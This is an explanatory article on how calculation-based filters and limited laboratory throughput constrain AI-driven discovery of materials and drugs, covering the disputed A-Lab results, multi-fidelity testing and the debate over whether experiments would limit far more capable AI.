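Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works, and the calculation passes 80% of the hits and 1% of the failures. A million candidates include 100 hits. The calculation passes 80 of them, along with 9,999 failures, so about 1 in 126 of the candidates that reach the laboratory works, 79 times the original rate. At 200 trials a day, the laboratory can test these candidates in about 50 days, whereas testing the full million would take almost 14 years. It never makes the 20 hits that the calculation rejected, so it won't find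 out that they work.

Dividing p′ by p gives the gain:

p′ / p = s / (f + p(s − f))

For any useful filter, s is larger than f, so the gain is always less than s/f, which is 80 here. The gain doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If the team computed a billion candidates instead of a million, 80,000 hits would pass the filter instead of 80, but so would ten million failures, and each hit would still take 126 trials on average. To do better, the team needs a more accurate calculation or a stricter pass mark, though a stricter mark lowers s as well as f.

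| Hits kept (s) | False alarms (f) | Hit rate after filtering | Gain | Limit (s/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1 in 1,251 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 1% | 1 in 126 | 79 | 80 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 | 99 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 21 | 476 | 500 |

When hits are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than keeping the last few hits, so teams add a second, more precise calculation and run it only on the 10,079 candidates that passed the first. If it keeps 80% of the remaining hits and a tenth of the remaining failures, the laboratory receives 64 hits and about 1,000 failures, or 1 hit in 17. The second calculation helps this much only if its errors differ from those of the first.

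Calculations cost money too. With the single filter, each hit takes 12,500 calculations and 126 physical trials. If a calculation costs 5 cents and a trial costs $50, each hit costs about $6,900, compared with $500,000 without the filter. Physical trials account for 91% of the $6,900, so making the calculations cheaper would save little.

Real filters can be much weaker than this example. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds, and eight formed. They then found three criteria that would have kept all eight, along with three of the 26 that didn't form, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Testing only the compounds that met these criteria would have raised the hit rate from 24% to 73%. If one compound in 10,000 could form, the same filter would raise the hit rate to only about 1 in 1,150.

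### A-Lab's 57 targets

The best-known attempt to synthesize a list of computationally predicted materials took place at A-Lab, the robotic powder laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose its targets. They started with compounds that the Materials Project listed as theoretical and that DFT predicted to be stable or within 10 meV per atom of stability. They then removed compounds containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a large collection of published recipes.

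This left 432 compounds. Further calculations predicted that 146 of them would not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water in the air. The team chose 57 whose ingredients it could easily get.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients. If none produced a sample that was mostly the target, another program used the results to suggest more. Robots mixed the powders, heated them at full temperature for four hours and measured the products with X-rays. In 17 days, the laboratory tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day.

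The team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that the campaign had produced no new materials.

The dispute was mainly about how to read the X-ray measurements. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. A-Lab's software looked for a combination of known and predicted structures that would explain each pattern. If two metals occupy separate, regular positions, the pattern often has peaks that are missing when the metals mix at random.

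Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 samples that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
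| The compound is correct, but chemists had already reported it | 3 |

One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees in its diffraction pattern. The sample's pattern lacked that peak and matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other targets contained lead and antimony, and closely matched disordered compounds from the 1980s.

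Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images, so they did not present their fits as definitive. Szymanski and colleagues later reanalyzed the original patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the new analysis. *Nature* published the result as an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues.

The correction removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 successes out of 57. It confirmed 36 of these and classed the other four as inconclusive. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends with "inorganic materials".

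The correction leaves open whether the materials matched the predictions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as a success if a partly disordered version forms, and acknowledge that other chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. Leeman and colleagues do not count a known disordered compound as a discovery. The first group therefore credits the campaign with 36 successes, while the second finds no new materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review that dates the correction to 2026, recommends that each study state whether it is reporting a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

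Checking whether a compound is new is also harder than it looks. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to exclude known compounds, but one they made was in the standard database of experimental crystal structures, although the Materials Project had labelled it theoretical.

The X-ray analysis also sometimes wrongly identifies a sample as a new compound. If new compounds are rare, even occasional errors of this kind can make up most of the reported discoveries.

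### What the calculations did for A-Lab

A-Lab's corrected success rate is 63%, but nobody knows how much the filter helped, because the lab never tried to make the compounds that the calculations had rejected.

Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between calculated stability and success among their 57 targets. All the targets had already passed the stability calculation, so this result doesn't mean the calculation is useless. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that the compounds that formed had been predicted to be stable by larger margins than most of those that didn't form.

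Of the 17 targets that A-Lab clearly failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Errors in the calculations probably explain only three. When people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

A-Lab needed a lot of trial and error even for the targets it made. Only 30% of the recipes worked, and it tried about ten for every target it made.

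The laboratory recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate products as an earlier one, the software could skip testing it at higher temperatures. This removed up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets.

The software also used DFT energies to avoid reactions likely to stall. In one case, the ingredients first formed two compounds, and the reaction stalled because turning them into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. Another set of ingredients went through a different intermediate, from which forming the target would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

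### Light-emitting molecules in Toronto

The Toronto group that searches for laser molecules used a smaller filter. In an earlier search, the group had trouble with molecules that didn't dissolve well, according to *A self-driving lab for discovering tunable and soluble organic lasers* (2025). For the new search, it chose a family of molecules built around fluorene, a rigid group of rings. Chemists can attach long chains to fluorene to help the molecule dissolve.

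Each molecule had a different core between two fluorene units, and the robots could join all three pieces in a single reaction. Many of the cores could be bought. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how the team designed 252 molecules that it could realistically make. The team used DFT to look for those likely to emit light at wavelengths above 500 nanometres, which are less common among laser molecules, and chose 51.

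The laboratory made, purified and measured about 15 molecules a day, so 51 would take four daily batches and all 252 would take 17. Two of the molecules emitted particularly well in the near infrared, beyond 700 nanometres. The researchers put these two into thin films and found that they began to amplify light at low thresholds, which is promising for a laser.

The filter passed about a fifth of the molecules, so it can't have improved the hit rate by more than a factor of five. If any of the 201 molecules it rejected were good near-infrared emitters, the gain was smaller.

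This problem suited calculation better than A-Lab's did. A molecule's bonds keep its atoms in place, so they can't swap positions as metal atoms in a crystal can. DFT can also estimate the colour of the emitted light from the molecule's energy levels. The chemists already had a reaction for joining the pieces, so they didn't need to search for a new recipe for each molecule.

Molecules that emit at longer wavelengths tend to lose more of their energy without producing light. The data published with the preprint include calculated wavelengths and the strength of each transition, but not these losses, so the team had to measure how brightly the molecules shone.

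### Deciding when to pay for a better test

A fixed filter puts every candidate through the same stages in the same order, whereas a multi-fidelity search selects either a quick test or a slow one at each step, depending on which is more worthwhile. It extends Bayesian optimisation, which normally selects only the next candidate to test.

*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains that the faster test can be a simulation, a quick measurement or a shortened version of a long experiment. The faster test has to estimate the same quantity as the slower one, as when one calculates a wavelength and the other measures it. Calculating whether a crystal is stable does not estimate how well it conducts ions, so the stability calculation and the conductivity measurement belong to separate stages of a workflow.

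A common model connects the two results for a candidate as

y_costly = ρ × y_cheap + δ

The software estimates the number ρ from candidates that have had both tests. The remainder δ covers the cheap test's errors, and it can vary between kinds of candidate. For example, if a calculation always overestimates the strength of alloys that contain chromium, the software can learn to correct the error from a few costly measurements, whereas a fixed filter would keep repeating it.

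The value of a calculation depends on the correlation r between its result and the experiment's. In a simple case where both follow bell curves, knowing the calculated result reduces the uncertainty about the experimental one to a fraction √(1 − r²) of its original size. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of the uncertainty, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87%.

In an invented example, a strength test costs $50, a hardness test costs $1, and their results have a correlation of 0.9. For an alloy that has had neither test, the hardness test removes more than half of the uncertainty about its strength. Repeating the hardness test adds almost nothing, so the laboratory has to spend $50 on a strength test to learn more. This is worthwhile if the alloy has a good chance of being the strongest so far. If not, the laboratory could spend the $50 on hardness tests for 50 other alloys.

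*A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts superconductors' critical current, the largest current a sample can carry without resistance. The model had only 30 resource-intensive measurements, and its predictions improved as the number of less demanding ones rose from 150 to 300 and then to 450. The example tested prediction rather than a search, so it doesn't show how many resource-intensive measurements a laboratory would avoid.

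*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, July 2026) proposes an AI agent that decides for each sample whether to make a costly measurement. A model predicts the result from cheap measurements and estimates its own uncertainty. The agent accepts the prediction if the uncertainty is low and orders the costly measurement if it is high.

Hur and Lee plan to use the method in a laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts. Within one family of alloys, a quick hardness test can often predict tensile strength, the pull a part can withstand before it breaks. The agent would also combine X-ray measurements, the alloy's composition and a calculated phase diagram to estimate how much of each crystal structure a part contains. This would save time on an electron microscope.

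If every sample gets a cheap test costing k and a share u also needs an expensive test costing c, the average cost per sample is k + uc. At the prices above, if one sample in five needs the strength test, the average is $11 instead of $50. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have not reported results, so the real value of u is unknown.

The saving also depends on whether the model reports high uncertainty when its predictions are likely to be wrong. Hur and Lee warn that hardness is a poor guide when parts break because of hidden pores. A hardness test can miss a pore deep inside a part. If the model's training data included few such parts, it may predict with high confidence that a weak one is strong.

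### When the compromise fails

If calculated scores correlate poorly with experimental results, the laboratory never tests most of the hits. The table shows a simple case in which true quality and calculated score both follow bell curves. The hits are the best 1 in every 10,000 candidates, and the laboratory tests the 1% with the highest scores.

| Correlation | Hits kept | Hit rate after filtering |
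|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 1 in 140 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 1 in 290 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 1 in 850 |
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes the laboratory's tests about 12 times as productive. Losing 88% of the hits may not matter in a search of a billion crystals, because thousands would remain. It matters much more in a small search like the one in Toronto, where a poor filter could easily have removed both of the best molecules from the list of 252.

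The correlation can also be lower among the top candidates than overall, so researchers need to check a calculation on the candidates it selects, as Ma and Zhao recommend.

Sometimes nobody can calculate the property a team wants. The team can still filter candidates by something else, such as stability, to avoid trying to make compounds that can't exist. But if stable compounds are no more likely than unstable ones to have the property, the filter won't help the team find it among the compounds that remain.

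Both difficulties arise with superconductors. Researchers can predict the critical temperature of conventional superconductors, and Di Gianluca and colleagues chose three of their 34 compounds partly because earlier calculations had predicted superconductivity above 2 kelvin. Two of the three didn't form, and chemists had already made the third. As Reed pointed out, no such calculation existed for high-temperature superconductors in 2017. Without one, a laboratory has to make each promising compound, cool it and measure its resistance.

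## How far experiments will limit more capable AI

An AI system that reasoned far better than any physicist would still need that measurement of resistance, unless it could work out the answer some other way. Writers disagree about how often it could. Some expect a highly capable AI to need far fewer experiments, while others expect it to spend most of its time waiting for results.

### Amdahl's law

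In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI agents. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of a research project and AI makes it s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

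S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes six months of a ten-month project and becomes instant, the other four months remain, so the project runs only 2.5 times faster. The gain is much smaller when the accelerated stage takes up less of the project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.235, and making it instant raises the factor to only 1.25.

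The same paper warns that the result changes if AI also speeds up the other stages. If thinking is instant and experimental work becomes e times faster, the speed-up is e / (1 − f). The table shows this speed-up for a project that is 60% thinking.

| Experimental work | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| Takes as long as before | 2.5 times |
| Takes half as long | 5 times |
| Takes a quarter as long | 10 times |
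| Takes a tenth as long | 25 times |

The dispute is mostly about e, and laboratories differ widely in how much they can raise it. The robotic laboratory that made lithium compounds has little room to do so, because heating takes up nearly all of each sample's time. In the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, incubation took only about five days of the six months, so the campaign would have been about 36 times faster if everything else had been instant. But much of that other time also went to physical work, so faster thinking alone would have saved much less time.

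Amdahl's law also assumes a project of fixed size. A chemist with a very fast AI assistant could start other projects while the furnace runs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, from 1988, which covers this case by assuming that people use extra processors to do more work in the same time. A laboratory with spare equipment could therefore answer more questions a year even if each one took as long as before.

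Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes an economic model of research output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), if AI did all the non-physical work on the same budget, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics. It would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take about 40% of researchers' time. Amdahl's law gives a 2.5-fold rise for the same 40%, so researchers in the model can presumably substitute one kind of work for another. If current AI were widely adopted, chemistry output would rise an estimated 1.41-fold.

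These are scenarios rather than measurements, and they don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. Researchers' working time also differs from calendar time. An overnight furnace run can add 21 hours to a project while taking up almost none of anyone's working day.

### The argument that the limit is soft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. On the book's website, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, a factor of only 2.5, because the hour in the shop stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but they think the comparison exaggerates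 the problem, because a good enough reasoner can use thought to replace experiments or speed them up.

Sometimes the answer is in existing data. During a solar eclipse in 1919, astronomers first measured the bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted, but by then his general theory of relativity had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory on that evidence, without waiting for the eclipse.

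Reasoning from Mercury's orbit also led astronomers astray. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, proposed that another unseen planet was disturbing Mercury. His guess was reasonable from the orbit alone, but astronomers spent decades looking for a planet that doesn't exist. A better reasoner might have found relativity sooner, but Einstein's success is one case picked from a history with many clever theories that failed.

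*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more modestly that where experiments still limit the speed of research, AI can compare far more past results with a hypothesis than any one person could, and use them to design a better next experiment. This seems hard to dispute, provided someone has recorded the relevant results.

Simulation can also replace a physical test, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite robots that learn entirely in simulation. But GNoME's crystals showed that a calculation can leave out something that matters in a furnace, no matter how well a system interprets the output.

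A reasoner might also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test. This works if the tests make independent errors. Suppose each has a random error r and all share an error b. The average of n tests then has a typical error of

√(b² + r²/n)

If each test has a random error of 50% and all tests share an error of 10%, running a hundred tests reduces the total error from 51% to about 11%. A million tests would still leave 10%. Thinking can help only if it identifies the shared error, which often requires a different kind of experiment.

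Combining tests is more powerful. In an invented example, exactly one of 1,024 additives makes a reaction work, and the others do nothing. A chemist numbers them from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing every additive that has a 1 in that position. Each result gives one digit of the right additive's number, so ten tests in a single round replace 1,024. The method fails if additives interfere with one another, and with 512 of them in each mixture, some probably would. More complicated designs can allow for some interference, and a very capable AI could gain a lot by devising them.

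Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to build faster instruments. They suggest, for example, engineering a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, so that the researcher places one laboratory order instead of many. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they mapped it more than five times as fast in those two years as in the previous 11.

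That did increase e, but only after a decade of development, and the new bacterium would need experiments of its own. Reading DNA was also unusually easy to speed up, because machines can read many tiny fragments at once. There are fewer ways to speed up a powder reacting in a furnace.

Finally, a system can avoid some tests by preparing for several answers at once. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPS engineers gave satellites one clock setting that allowed for relativity and another that didn't. This is easy with one uncertain fact and two possibilities. With ten such facts there are 1,024 combinations, and a patient can't take a drug designed to work under all of them.

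Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position between the two camps in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought a hundredfold speed-up much less likely, because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amodei argued that a few discoveries drive much of biology and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. Researchers noticed CRISPR, a repeated pattern in bacterial DNA, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. They spent some of those years on experiments to find out what the pattern does, so better reasoning couldn't have saved all of that time. By Amdahl's law, if physical work takes 40% of the time and thinking becomes instant, a tenfold speed-up requires the physical work to go four times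 faster. That is demanding, but less than the median acceleration factor of six that self-driving labs have reported, mostly in small searches and from replayed data.

### The argument that the limit is hard

Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, which is building laboratories for AI. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he imagines a superintelligent system that has surveyed all human knowledge, thrown out inconsistent claims and run some simulations. He says it would still have several hypotheses about the world, and only an experiment could show which was true.

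Fedus thinks published data on materials are a poor substitute for new experiments. Two groups can do the same experiment and get different results. A sentence such as "we synthesized this material" leaves out many details of the process, and almost nobody publishes failures. AlphaFold, by contrast, could learn from decades of carefully collected protein structures. A protein's sequence also largely determines its shape, whereas two pieces of metal with the same composition can behave differently if they cooled at different rates.

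AI can't recover a detail that nobody recorded, however well it reasons. But the shortage of data isn't permanent, because laboratories can produce new data and record their failures. The shortage therefore shows that AI needs experiments at first, but it is weaker evidence of how many AI would need once it had good data.

Another argument is that more ideas just lengthen the queue for the laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

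The survey only partly supports the hard view. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Later stages of research also don't always involve laboratory work. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

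A long queue of ideas can also be useful if the laboratory picks well from it. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a laboratory has time to test only one. The best of ten ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. If AI could rank the ideas perfectly, going from ten to 1,000 would roughly double the advantage without any extra experiments. If its rankings had a correlation of 0.3 with the real results, the advantage would rise from about 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, and with no correlation the extra 990 ideas would not help. Codreanu and his colleagues did not study the quality of the ideas in the queue, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing.

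Checking AI output also takes time, and 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on it. Gamble points out that checking a prediction about a physical system means running the experiment.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it helps them finish tasks faster. But all the respondents were academics on a special ChatGPT plan, and Liao and colleagues also warn that faster tasks may have little effect on overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

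### From discovery to use

Delays after a discovery are the hardest to remove. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Regulators usually require a large trial of this kind before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, and designing the drug faster with AI would not have shortened that wait.

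If finding a drug took four years and testing it in people took eight, finding it instantly would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.5.

Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect, as it does for replicates. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised within a year of their design. But researchers could count infections in those trials within months because a pandemic was under way. Lung scarring usually gets worse over years, and observing a year of treatment takes at least a year, however well the drug works.

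Clinical trials also need a minimum number of patients to test safety. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. AI could reduce that number only if regulators trusted its predictions enough to accept them as evidence, and earning that trust would take many trials.

New materials face similar delays. Manufacturers of aircraft and military equipment put new parts through tests that can take years and cost tens of millions of dollars. A factory may then have to make at least 10,000 times as much of the material as the laboratory did, and suppliers can't immediately provide more of the ingredients.

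These delays slow the use of a discovery more than they slow further discoveries. A laboratory can use a new alloy in its own instruments long before an airline would fly planes made with it. Some of the delay comes from rules that governments can change, although many exist because earlier products failed.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 17 fields, some with proofs that the program Lean can check. According to 机器之心, an internal model produced them all, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode.

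In *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (2026), ETH Zurich economist Andrin Spescha argues that fields advance faster when their tests are quick, cheap and easy to run in parallel, and when researchers can find and correct errors in them. His fast examples include laboratory chemistry and biology, where researchers can repeat an experiment the following week. His slow examples are sciences that study economies and societies, because researchers can't repeat events such as recessions.

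Easy checking may not be the only reason AI has succeeded in mathematics. Mathematicians also write down nearly everything another mathematician needs to follow a proof, so AI had better material to learn from. AlphaFold made rapid progress in a field where experiments are slow, once biologists had done enough of them. AI's record in mathematics shows how fast it can move without a laboratory, but not how much a better reasoner could achieve with the same number of experiments. To test that, researchers would have to give successive generations of AI the same physical problem and budget, and compare how many trials each used.

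### Building more laboratories

Companies and governments are trying to raise the number of experiments. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round in 2025 and has built a laboratory in Menlo Park, California. The US government's Genesis Mission brings together companies, universities and government to speed up science with AI. Anthropic, one of its partners, describes it as a multi-billion-dollar initiative. The figure DeepMind has given for its planned UK laboratory is far above those published by working materials laboratories.

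| Laboratory | Trials a day | Planned or measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, materials | Hundreds | Planned |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5, protein mixtures | About 200 | Measured |
| A-Lab's first campaign, powders | 21 | Measured |
| Toronto, light-emitting molecules | About 15 | Measured |
| Berkeley's lithium compounds | 6.6 | Measured |

Making hundreds of powders a day is ambitious but doesn't require new science. With the type of furnace and 21-hour heating used for the lithium compounds, DeepMind would need about 44 furnaces to make 300 powders a day, along with enough robots and X-ray machines to keep up.

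A laboratory running 300 trials a day would need more than six years of random search to have an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million material. Ten such laboratories would need less than eight months. Extra laboratories would help much less in a search where each round depends on the results of the last.

Some experiments are also unsuitable for robots, even with more money. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

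Periodic Labs had a different problem. Soon after its first small laboratory started up, scientists and engineers told Fedus it was producing more data than they could understand. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray patterns. The model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's benchmark. The dispute about A-Lab's compounds centred on how to interpret such patterns, so more reliable interpretation could give a laboratory more usable results from the furnaces it already has.
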